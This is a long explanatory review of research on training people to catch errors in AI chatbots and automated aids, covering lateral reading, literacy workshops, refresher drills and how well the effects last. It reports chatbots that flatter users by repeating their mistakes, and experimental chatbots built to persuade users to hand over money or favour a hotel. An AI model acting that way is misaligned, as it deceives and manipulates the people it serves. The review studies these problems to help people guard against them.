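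This is evidence that students' judgement improved as well as their confidence, but the test covered more than lateral reading. In one task, students had to notice the conflict of interest in an article on small-business technology by the head of eBay. In another, they had to compare an official chart with an unattributed one. Students could do some of this without leaving the page, so the total score doesn't show how much lateral reading contributed.

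An earlier version of the course, which six teachers taught to 441 students, covered more strategies. Scores rose, but the researchers cut the number of strategies and gave lateral reading more time after reading students' answers and talking to teachers. Someone planning a short course on chatbots could start with one method of checking and have students practise it repeatedly.

A study with college students shows that checking can increase far more than accuracy. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course. Students watched videos, evaluated nutrition sources, and then saw a recording of an expert evaluating the same ones. Before and after the course, they judged a website on climate change that received money from fossil fuel companies.

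At the start, 3 of the 87 students looked at another source, and 2 of them correctly questioned the site. Afterwards, 67 students (77%) looked at another source, but only 36 of them (41% of all students) correctly questioned the site. The other 31 decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

That is still a large improvement, and it carried over from nutrition to climate change. Average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. But there was no untrained group, so practice with the test could explain some of the gain. Both versions of the climate task used an untrustworthy site, so a student who had become suspicious of everything would have done well. A trustworthy site with an amateurish design, like the malaria charity's, would have been a better test.

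A Canadian programme called CTRL-F reached many more students. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, studied 2,278 middle and high school students who took it. The researchers could compare 316 of them with 287 students who had the same teachers but didn't take the course. Of the trained students, 994 also took a delayed test, whereas Breakstone and colleagues tested theirs only before and after the modules. According to Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation*, students left the page to investigate 11% of the time before the course and 59% after it.

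Students may keep their old habits after learning a new one. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers* describes a trial with younger students. After the lessons, more students searched for an unfamiliar site's name, but they also kept using novice strategies. A student might search for a site's name and still trust the site because it looks professional.

All of these trials used websites or social media posts. They are good evidence that a few hours of teaching can get students to check other sources, but they don't show that students will do the same with a chatbot, whose answer may already look like a summary of several sources.

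### AI-literacy lessons and wrong answers

Many AI-literacy courses measure only knowledge or confidence, and even knowledge can be hard to improve. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 adults an interactive tutorial on an AI topic, a text version of it, or no tutorial. Later scores did not differ significantly between the three groups once the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. Some scores on the topic of language models fell in all three groups.

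Other experiments have recorded what people do with an AI's answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, showed examples of its errors, and gave advice on using it, and took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

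| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 49% | 56% |
| Refused right recommendations | 37% | 19% |

The difference in accepting wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, but the difference in refusing right ones was statistically significant. Calculated from these averages, d′ was 0.37 for students who read the full text and 0.73 for the others. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. It also made them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

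These estimates are rough because the study had only 36 students. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had rushed through the full text, which makes the groups less comparable. They cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced over-reliance on AI, so short texts may work in some settings. But these results don't support assuming that students will use ChatGPT better after reading a page about its weaknesses.

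Refusing a wrong recommendation didn't guarantee a right answer either. Students in the two groups refused wrong recommendations 69 times, but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases.

One of the puzzles asks the reader to match four people to the ages 3, 8, 12 and 14. Siiri's age plus Emma's must be a multiple of five, and so must Siiri's plus Rita's. ChatGPT gave Siiri's age as 14 and at one point gave someone else's as 6, which isn't on the list. Adding 14 to any of the other three ages gives 17, 22 or 26, so a student could have rejected the answer within seconds, but 21 of the 36 accepted it. An outside source wouldn't have helped much here. For maths, code and other problems with stated conditions, a course should teach people to put the answer back into the question and see whether it fits.

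### A workshop that changed how students used a chatbot

Practice gave more encouraging results in a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, students aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed flawed answers together, then worked on tasks in small groups. For each task, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

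Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems, which the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the students didn't know this.

Workshop students accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Both groups accepted complete prompts about equally often, so the workshop students weren't simply rejecting everything. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and averaged higher final scores (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

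The workshop changed what students did and probably helped them be right a little more often. It barely changed how they rated their own attitudes and understanding, so a feedback form at the end of the session would have missed most of the benefit.

The comparison is weaker than in a randomised trial because timetables determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 students attended but missed the test. Some of the difference in scores may come from prior differences in science ability.

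The students also practised looking for missing information and asking the chatbot follow-up questions, but the workshop didn't teach them lateral reading, where they would compare its claims with outside sources. Follow-up questions can fix a vague answer but are much less reliable for finding a false one, since the same chatbot supplies the correction.

### When a chatbot repeats the user's mistakes

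Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a chatbot's second opinion can seem more independent than it is. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. The participants imagined a survival emergency and ranked items by usefulness, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did this for two scenarios before a lesson and two after it.

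All participants watched a video on AI literacy that warned about sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to notice when the AI was merely agreeing with them, to keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, and to ask for criticism and evidence.

Neither group's final rankings became measurably more accurate after the lesson. People who began with more poor choices got more poor choices back from the AI, and their final rankings tended to be worse when its advice repeated more of their own errors. The special training made the AI less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, but it didn't reduce how often the AI repeated the user's wrong items.

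Both groups saw the literacy video, so we can't tell from the experiment how people with no training would have changed. It does show that better prompting is an unreliable way to get independent advice. People who write down a first answer should not tell it to the chatbot when asking for a second opinion. If they already have, they can ask the question neutrally in a new conversation. They still need to check an outside source in either case.

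### Playing the part of a language model

People may also resist a chatbot more after seeing how chatbots are trained to please. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose between acceptable answers based on which would earn the higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes, make things up, and use emotion or personal details to persuade.

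The experiment randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without offering a cause, and the third recommended hotels but favoured one. No real money changed hands.

Across the three scenarios, players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group. If half of the comparison group were persuaded, for example, about 37% of players would be. The evidence is fairly thin, since the data are compatible with a reduction in odds anywhere from 4% to 65%.

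Players also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But this difference did not explain the fall in persuasion, because people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. A course could therefore raise self-rated literacy and reduce persuasion, and its organisers could wrongly conclude that the first caused the second.

Players were less likely to pay the chatbot with no cause, but they were also less likely to donate to the charity. Fan and colleagues point to some signs of better judgement, such as that players who did donate gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot. These averages include only people whom each chatbot had persuaded, so they are weak evidence that players could tell good requests from bad.

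None of the three scenarios measured factual accuracy. No hotel was the single right choice, and refusing to donate isn't an error. LLMimic may be useful against manipulation, but a trainer who wants people to catch false statements needs a test that includes true and false statements. The experiment also tested people straight after the game.

### When prompt training makes things worse

Workplace AI courses often focus on prompting, on the reasonable view that better questions get better answers. A study of management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found an unwanted side effect of this approach. The study first appeared in 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

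The researchers chose one task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants read interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo with a recommendation and the reasons for it. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus an overview of how to use it that included training in prompt engineering.

MIT Sloan reports that correctness was 13 percentage points lower with GPT-4 than without it, and 24 points lower for consultants who had also received the overview. The trained group therefore did about 11 points worse than the untrained group using the same AI. Dell'Acqua attributes the losses to people's tendency to "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

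It is less certain why the overview made this worse. The overview may have made the consultants more confident in the tool, or helped them get more polished arguments for a wrong recommendation. The result also comes from one task and an AI model that newer ones have long overtaken. Prompt training may well help on work the AI does well, as clearer prompts did for the French students.

Still, knowing how to prompt did not get the consultants to use the interviews and financial data in front of them well enough to catch the AI's mistakes. A prompting course should therefore include at least one task on which the AI gives a persuasive wrong answer. Learners could write a good prompt, then mark each claim in the reply with the line of the source material that supports it. They would need to check any claim without a supporting line further before putting it in the memo.

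## How long the effects last and how far they carry

Training against automation bias has to work when an aid next fails, which may be months after the course, and the aid may be one the course didn't cover. Most experiments test people on the day they train them. The table shows the longest delays in experiments with aids, along with delayed tests of reasoning courses for doctors.

| Training | Delay | Measure | What remained |
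|---|---|---|---|
| One false diagnosis early in a session | Up to two hours | Checking of diagnoses, and commission errors | More thorough checking, but no clear difference in errors (2 of 22 people against 3 of 22) |
| AI-literacy workshop | Two days | Use of a chatbot on science problems | Fewer incomplete prompts accepted (51.5% against 66.7%) |
| Practice with automation that missed faults | One week | Response to a false diagnosis | No sign of protection |
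| Practice with look-alike diseases | One week | Accuracy just after a misleading case | 0.40 against 0.24 |
| Seminar on cognitive biases | More than three weeks | Diagnosis of written cases | No measurable benefit |
| Course on cognitive biases | At least a year | Awareness of biases | Greater awareness |

Only two of these tests measured whether people followed an aid's wrong diagnosis, and the longer of their two delays was one week. The workshop test came close to measuring this, since students had to judge a real chatbot's answers, but *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* recommends longer studies of both retention and transfer. The other three tests didn't involve an aid, and neither did the delayed test that 994 Canadian students took after learning lateral reading.

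No published experiment appears to have tested trained people after weeks of ordinary work with an aid that was nearly always right. For longer follow-ups, trainers have to look at courses that taught people to resist biased reasoning, false news or unreliable health claims. This evidence is indirect because it shows how long a lesson in careful judgement can last, but not whether people will keep checking an aid that is nearly always right.

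### Debiasing games after two or three months

The US intelligence community funded some of the longest follow-ups because it wanted analysts to reason with less bias. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a computer game of about an hour with a 30-minute video. In the first experiment, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out three biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems with feedback. The video explained the same biases and suggested ways to avoid them, but gave no practice.

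The first game reduced bias scores by 46% immediately and by 35% eight weeks later. A second game, about three other biases, reduced scores by 32% immediately and by 24% after twelve weeks, so about three-quarters of each game's effect remained. The videos had smaller effects at first (19% and 26%), and the reductions were 20% and 19% in later tests.

The first game's effect on confirmation bias, the bias most relevant to aids, fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58, a larger drop than for either of the other two biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Someone who has accepted an aid's diagnosis may read the gauges this way.

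Right after training, people who had watched the first video were better at recognising biases than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100 against 59), but their own answers were more biased.

Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a later experiment in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, they too gave less biased answers. The games had a larger effect, so practice with the test probably explains only part of the games' benefit.

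Few other studies have followed people for this long. A review by Korteling and colleagues found 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after debiasing training. Eleven of them used games, videos or slides, mostly to teach people about the same six biases, and no follow-up was longer than 12 weeks. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that such training would substantially improve real-life decisions, and called for follow-ups of at least a year.

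### Misinformation training and the effect of an early test

Training against misinformation has faded faster in some experiments. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn common manipulation tricks by spreading invented false stories. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) compared its players with people who played Tetris. In one experiment, where researchers tested people regularly, *Bad News* players were still better at rating false headlines as unreliable after three months. In another, without regular testing, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after two months.

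This suggests that the tests helped people keep what they had learned. An experiment with a short video supports this over a much shorter period. After 48 hours, people who had taken a test straight after the video were still better than an untrained group at picking out untrustworthy posts. People who took their first test after 48 hours did no better than the untrained group.

A delayed test can overstate how much ordinary trainees will retain if everyone in the study also took an early test. Morewedge and colleagues tested everyone immediately after the training, so a hospital that showed its staff the same video without a test might see less benefit two months later.

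Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, avoided this problem in their experiments with a text and a game by testing different people at each delay. The text warned readers about a misleading claim that scientists disagree about climate change. Its effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterwards, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, although one of their two statistical methods gave only weak support for the last figure. The game, *Bad News*, had a similar initial effect of 0.78, but after nine days the effect was 0.24 and could have been due to chance.

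Format alone evidently doesn't determine how long the effects of training last, since a game did best in one set of experiments and the effect of a different game faded quickly in another. The two games also taught different things. The debiasing game gave players feedback on their own biased decisions, while *Bad News* had its players practise producing misinformation and then tested whether they could recognise it.

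### Health lessons that still helped after a year

The longest follow-ups with good comparison groups come from East Africa, where researchers taught people to judge claims about medical treatments. In Uganda, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, 2020) randomly assigned 120 schools to teach lessons to children aged about 10 to 12 or carry on as usual. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, 2020) taught many of the same ideas to parents. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, 2024) combined three later trials with older students in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda.

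The table shows trained people's lead over untrained people, adjusted for differences between the groups. The last column divides the later lead by the earlier one.

| Programme | Teaching | Lead at first | Lead after a year | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan primary schools | Nine 80-minute lessons | 20.0 points in average score | 16.7 points | 84% |
| Secondary schools in three countries | Ten 40-minute lessons | 33.3 points in pass rate | 25.6 points | 77% |
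| Ugandan parents | Podcast over 7 to 10 weeks | 15.5 points in average score | 6.7 points | 43% |

Semakula and colleagues report retention differently, as the trained group's later score divided by its earlier one, adjusted for guessing. Retention was 127% for the children and 71% for the parents. But children in the untrained schools also improved over the year, so the 127% includes learning that didn't come from the lessons. A better way to compare courses is by the trained group's lead over an untrained group at both dates.

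In the Ugandan schools, only 62% of the trained group and 45% of the untrained group took the follow-up test. Under the most pessimistic assumption Nsangi and colleagues tested, the trained children would still have been 6.4 points ahead.

One of the twelve ideas in the children's lessons was that an expert's opinion alone is not a reliable enough basis for a claim. This is close to the problem of automation bias. A year later, 67.6% of the trained children answered both questions on this idea correctly, compared with 43.2% of the others, but the test used multiple-choice questions rather than real decisions.

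The programmes with the longest-lasting effects gave people repeated practice in applying a few ideas to different examples. The Ugandan lessons combined a comic-book story with exercises and class activities, and the last lesson reviewed the main points. Parents heard two podcast episodes a week, with recaps of earlier ones, but they mostly listened. Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice could have slowed the parents' decline.

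This is a reasonable guess, but the trials don't prove it. The children also had 12 hours of lessons, went to school throughout the following year, and had teachers who still knew the material well. The debiasing videos kept most of their modest effect for two or three months without any practice. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to the same number of hours of either listening or practice, then test them a year later.

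### Good results that depend on the AI

People can also do well during training because an AI is helping them, then lose the benefit without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

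People's accuracy rose by an average of about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot's help. But on the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

Rani and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of dependence on the AI, but the study had no group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot. People may instead have put less effort into the last task of their third session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). People showed no sign of learning to spot fakes, but the evidence that the chatbot made them worse is weak.

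People also had little reason to check the chatbot. Before the study, the researchers removed the six news items that it had misjudged, so people practised with an AI that was almost always right. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to do better on fake news before using the chatbot if its earlier conversations with them had included guiding questions, and worse if it had given away the answer at the start. The researchers didn't assign these styles at random, so the pattern is a reason to test them but doesn't show that they caused the difference.

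Trainers should include some cases without the AI in both the early and the late test. Trainees who improve only when the AI is available have learned to get help from it, which may be useful, but they will be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Another case

Transfer can mean catching a similar error in a new case, with a different aid, or in a different field. Transfer to new cases is the easiest to achieve, and there is good evidence that training can produce it. Both the French workshop and the Brazilian exercise with look-alike diseases helped people with problems they had not practised.

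Transfer can also extend slightly beyond the ideas taught. The Ugandan test included an idea that the lessons had left out, that two things can occur together without one causing the other. After a year, 36.4% of the trained children answered both questions on it correctly, compared with 27.3% of the others. The gap was smaller than for most of the ideas they had studied, but it suggests that the lessons taught something more general than twelve separate rules.

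Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias, three of which their game taught. Eight weeks later, players showed less bias than before on all six. The improvement was larger on the untaught forms (0.65 standard deviations, against 0.24 on the taught ones), which is odd if the lessons caused all of it. Practice with the test may have contributed, but the study had no untrained group to show how much.

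Training may not carry over to a new case if the aid fails in a different way. In the control-room experiments, practice with missed alarms did not help people catch false diagnoses.

### Another aid

No published experiment appears to have trained people on one aid's failures and then counted their commission and omission errors with a different aid, but there is evidence that distrust can spread from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, found that when an algorithm made a mistake in a government service, people were more inclined to expect another algorithm to fail than they were to expect another official to fail when an official had made the mistake.

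These experiments concerned opinions of public services, so they don't show how people would use a new aid's advice. But general distrust should carry over to a new aid more easily than skill in checking, because a person can distrust the aid without knowing anything about it. For example, a doctor may have learned to look up recent medicines because her prescribing software lacks data on them. If her hospital then installs software that reads chest X-rays, she can distrust it from the first day, but she won't have learned from her earlier training which tumours it tends to miss or where on the image to look for them.

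Suspicion without that knowledge does more harm when the new aid is better than the old one. Suppose doctors trained on the old software behave like the trainees in the earlier example, accepting 40% of wrong advice instead of 60%, and 90% of right advice instead of 98%. If they carry these habits to a new aid that is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, they will avoid two commission errors but reject right advice about 79 more times.

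Some checking habits should carry over to a new aid more easily than knowledge of one aid's weak points. Writing down your own answer before looking at the advice works with almost any aid, and so does deciding beforehand what evidence would prove the advice wrong. A doctor would still have to learn what that evidence looks like on an X-ray.

### Another field

People who reason well in one field often fail to do so in another. Morewedge and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions. Forecasters get clear and frequent feedback on their rain forecasts, but this doesn't seem to teach them to judge their certainty in general.

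People may apply a general rule more readily in new fields if they learn it as a rule. In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught students that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. On an immediate test, the students applied the rule about equally well in both fields. Two weeks later, they did worse in the field they had not practised, though still better than untrained students. An immediate test can therefore exaggerate how widely people will apply a lesson, as well as how long its effect lasts.

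Korteling and colleagues found only one debiasing study that measured real behaviour outside the training. Graduate business students played the missing-neighbour game and also worked on a business case that resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They didn't know the case tested the training. Students who had already played the game, up to 52 days earlier, were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the case's starting hypothesis.

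The reviewers describe this as transfer in about 19% of the students and call the number low, but the figure compares trained with untrained students and doesn't show how many individuals the game helped. Their stronger objection is that the students may have learned one useful trick, to look for evidence against a hypothesis, without becoming less biased in general. That trick would still be useful against automation bias, because someone who looks for evidence against an aid's diagnosis is more likely to find its errors.

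The evidence on cognitive biases in general is less encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials of lessons meant to reduce these biases in students. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, and every trial had weaknesses that could have distorted its result. The reviewers could not tell whether the benefit carried over to decisions outside the classroom.

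A hospital or airline that replaces an aid should therefore expect to train its staff again. It can test them on a short set of cases with the new aid to find out how much they already know. If staff who took the earlier course catch more of the new aid's errors than those who didn't, without rejecting its correct advice more often, they may need only a short lesson on how it fails.

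## Why the effects fade and how to schedule refreshers

People may stop catching an aid's errors after training because they forget what they learned, or because months of correct advice make checking seem pointless. They may also stop expecting errors because errors are rare, or keep checking without taking in what they see. The same person can have all of these problems, but they call for different refreshers.

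| Explanation | What it predicts | Refresher it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Performance falls with time since training, even in people who haven't used the aid | Practice spaced over weeks or months |
| Learned carelessness | Checking falls as correct advice accumulates, and recovers after a failure | A failure that the person notices |
| Rarity | People miss more errors when errors are rarer, even if they know how to find them | More frequent errors, some of them seeded |
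| Inattentive checking | Logs show complete checks, but people can't say what they saw | Questions that people can answer only by using the evidence |

A hospital could start to separate the effect of forgetting from that of repeatedly receiving correct advice by testing doctors who have just returned from three months' leave alongside colleagues who kept working. The returning doctors should do worse if forgetting is the main problem, while their colleagues should do worse if the main problem is correct advice.

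### Forgetting and learned carelessness

People forget some of what they learn even when they aren't using an automated aid. Maertens and colleagues tested a text about climate misinformation that lost about half its effect in eight days, although its readers had not received a run of correct advice that could have made them careless.

Reichenbach and colleagues describe learned carelessness as a loop in which each correct diagnosis from the aid makes people check a little less, and nothing goes wrong to stop them. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue before an error interrupts it.

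Their experiment supports the beginning of this loop better than the end. Students who experienced no early failure became more trusting over the first hour and a half, but their checking did not fall measurably in two hours. Months of work might have a different effect. Trust also dropped less after a second failure than after a first, so repeated drills may become less effective.

Real errors are often too rare to break the loop. If an aid errs once in 200 cases, a person who handles 400 cases after the course has about a 13% chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) of meeting no errors. If people notice only half of the errors they meet, about 37% will notice none, and the aid will seem to them to have made no mistakes since the course.

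### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who are trying hard to find something miss it more often when it is rare. WBUR (2011) reported an example from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, based on his laboratory experiments. If 20 of 40 X-rayed bags contain weapons, a typical searcher misses about four of the 20. If the same 20 are among 1,000 bags, the searcher misses eight or nine.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

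Most of this research concerns searching images, but a person reviewing an aid's advice is also looking for rare errors. If the same shift occurs, another lesson on recognising errors will do little for someone who can already recognise them but no longer expects any.

Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A hospital that tells doctors the outcome of every routine case could therefore make them less ready to report an error. It should probably give immediate feedback on seeded failures and real errors, and summarise the rest occasionally, though there is little research on summaries.

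### Verification Learning Theory

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) combines forgetting and the effect of correct advice in one mathematical model. The model describes people who practise judging claims with an AI assistant and read a correct explanation from another source after each claim. It predicts how well they will judge new claims months later without the assistant.

It starts with how reliable a person believes the assistant to be:

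- Perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

The trainer states a reliability of ρ₀, and the trainee gives this statement as much weight as κ observed cases. The trainee has seen n verdicts from the assistant, m of which were right.

Suppose a trainer says that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and the trainee gives this as much weight as 20 cases, 18 of them correct. After 100 correct verdicts, her estimate of its accuracy rises to (18 + 100) ÷ 120, or about 98%. If 10 of the 100 verdicts are wrong and she finds out, her estimate stays at (18 + 90) ÷ 120, or 90%. A stated error rate therefore loses its influence if people never see the errors.

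The formula weights old and recent verdicts equally. After 1,000 correct verdicts, one failure would lower the trainee's belief only from 99.8% to 99.7%, so an occasional drill would be almost useless for experienced staff. That prediction is probably too pessimistic. In Berlin, one failure after 20 correct diagnoses lowered trust to slightly below its starting level, whereas the formula predicts that someone who started at 90% would still be above 90%.

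Next, the person may or may not check. Trattner writes the probability of a check as T + (1 − T)h, where T is 1 if the task can't be done without a check and 0 if the person can just copy the assistant's verdict. The chance of a voluntary check, h, falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort. It rises with people's confidence in their own ability to judge evidence. When T is 1, h drops out of the formula, so the assistant's perceived reliability doesn't affect whether the person checks.

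In Trattner's example, a sports drink is claimed to help adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The assistant correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A trainee asked only for a verdict can copy the assistant's, but one asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict has to notice that the trial didn't study the people the claim is about.

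Each time a trainee actually checks the system's advice, she strengthens her memory of the rule she used, even if she gets the answer wrong, because she reads the explanation afterwards. Reading the explanation without checking first adds much less. The memory fades between uses, but more slowly if she spaces her practice.

The model therefore predicts that people who can copy answers will learn more from an assistant they believe is fallible, while people who have to check will learn equally from any assistant. Trattner simulated this with 1,000 sets of assumed values. Simulated people checked every claim when the task required it, but when they could copy, they checked 57% of claims with an assistant that made errors and 16% with one they believed was always right. When checking was required, spreading the same practice over three weekly sessions instead of one raised accuracy 90 days later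 by a median of 1.6 percentage points.

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from tests on people. Doubt might also make people check more thoroughly, and then an assistant's reliability would still matter when checking is required. Trattner estimates that ruling out an effect of more than 2 points would take about 530 people in each group. The model also leaves out everyday work where nobody notices the errors, so using it to plan refreshers goes beyond what it covers.

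The question about the sports-drink trial is still a useful model for a refresher because it could reveal when people check without paying attention. Some of the Berlin students who followed a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. A trainer could ask such students which reading would have to be different for the aid's diagnosis to be right and what that reading shows now, which they couldn't answer just by having opened it.

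### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including having them search in pairs and answer more slowly. Only giving them bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people practiced on 300 X-rays, then searched 1,000 bags for weapons without feedback. Only 2% of these bags contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted the search. In each burst, half the bags held a weapon and people got feedback. They then missed rare weapons no more often than frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at telling weapons from harmless objects. In later studies of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists, who look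 for cancer in cell samples, bursts also made people better at telling targets from non-targets.

The bursts added 400 bags to every 1,000, which is more extra work than most workplaces could handle, and it is unclear how long their effect lasts. Chen and Howe estimated that it lasts a few dozen cases. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a longer effect among 803 people who judged sets of 80 skin images online. When half the images in a set showed skin cancer and people received feedback, they were more willing to report cancer throughout the next set. The effect did not weaken measurably with longer delays between sets, which could be a day or more, but people chose when to return, so the delays were not random.

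Extra targets seem to work about as well scattered as in a burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised detection in the original 250, whether the added displays were grouped or scattered, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

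In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other. This agrees with the control-room experiments, so seeded failures need to include every kind of error that matters.

Becker and colleagues also tracked the eyes of 32 people. With the extra targets, the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change measurably. More frequent errors may therefore get people to look in the right place without making them check more attentively, which is another reason to ask them what they saw.

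### Seeded failures at work

Airports already do something similar. Becker and colleagues describe threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system, but those airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are secret.

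Seeded cases can also show whether people need a refresher. Airports use them to measure detection rates, according to the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. It also notes that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time.

Researchers have proposed "reliance drills" that apply this idea to AI. An organisation would place known mistakes in an AI's advice and see whether staff caught them. For example, a hospital's prescribing software could raise a false alert or withhold a real one. The airport and laboratory results make such drills worth trying. However, those searchers were looking for objects in images, whereas a doctor may have to read several pages to find a mistake in advice.

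Staff may learn to recognise the drills instead of the errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the system, and tested this with security officers. A fictional patient's unusual record number or suspiciously tidy history could also give away a medical drill. The hospital should build drills from the aid's own past mistakes, vary when they appear, and retire each one before staff can tell each other about it. It can then ask a few experienced doctors to pick out the drills from a mix of drills and real cases. If they can do so without checking the aid's advice, the drills need more work.

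Staff can know that drills exist without knowing which cases they are. Chen and Howe told people that they had added targets, raising the share of images with one from 4% to 44%. People still searched longer before deciding that nothing was there (22.8 seconds on average, compared with 13.5). They found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in discrimination over having two people read each image, and they do not recommend a clinical trial of their method. A hospital running drills should therefore also count how often doctors refuse correct advice.

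A drill must never affect a patient's care. The safest version uses a fictional patient whose prescriptions can't reach the pharmacy. If a drill has to use a real patient's record, the software should reveal the planted error as soon as the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, block any order based on it, and show the correct advice. The doctor should then review the case again, since it may also contain a real problem. Staff should treat every suspected error as real until the software identifies it as part of the drill, and the hospital should suspend drills in emergencies.

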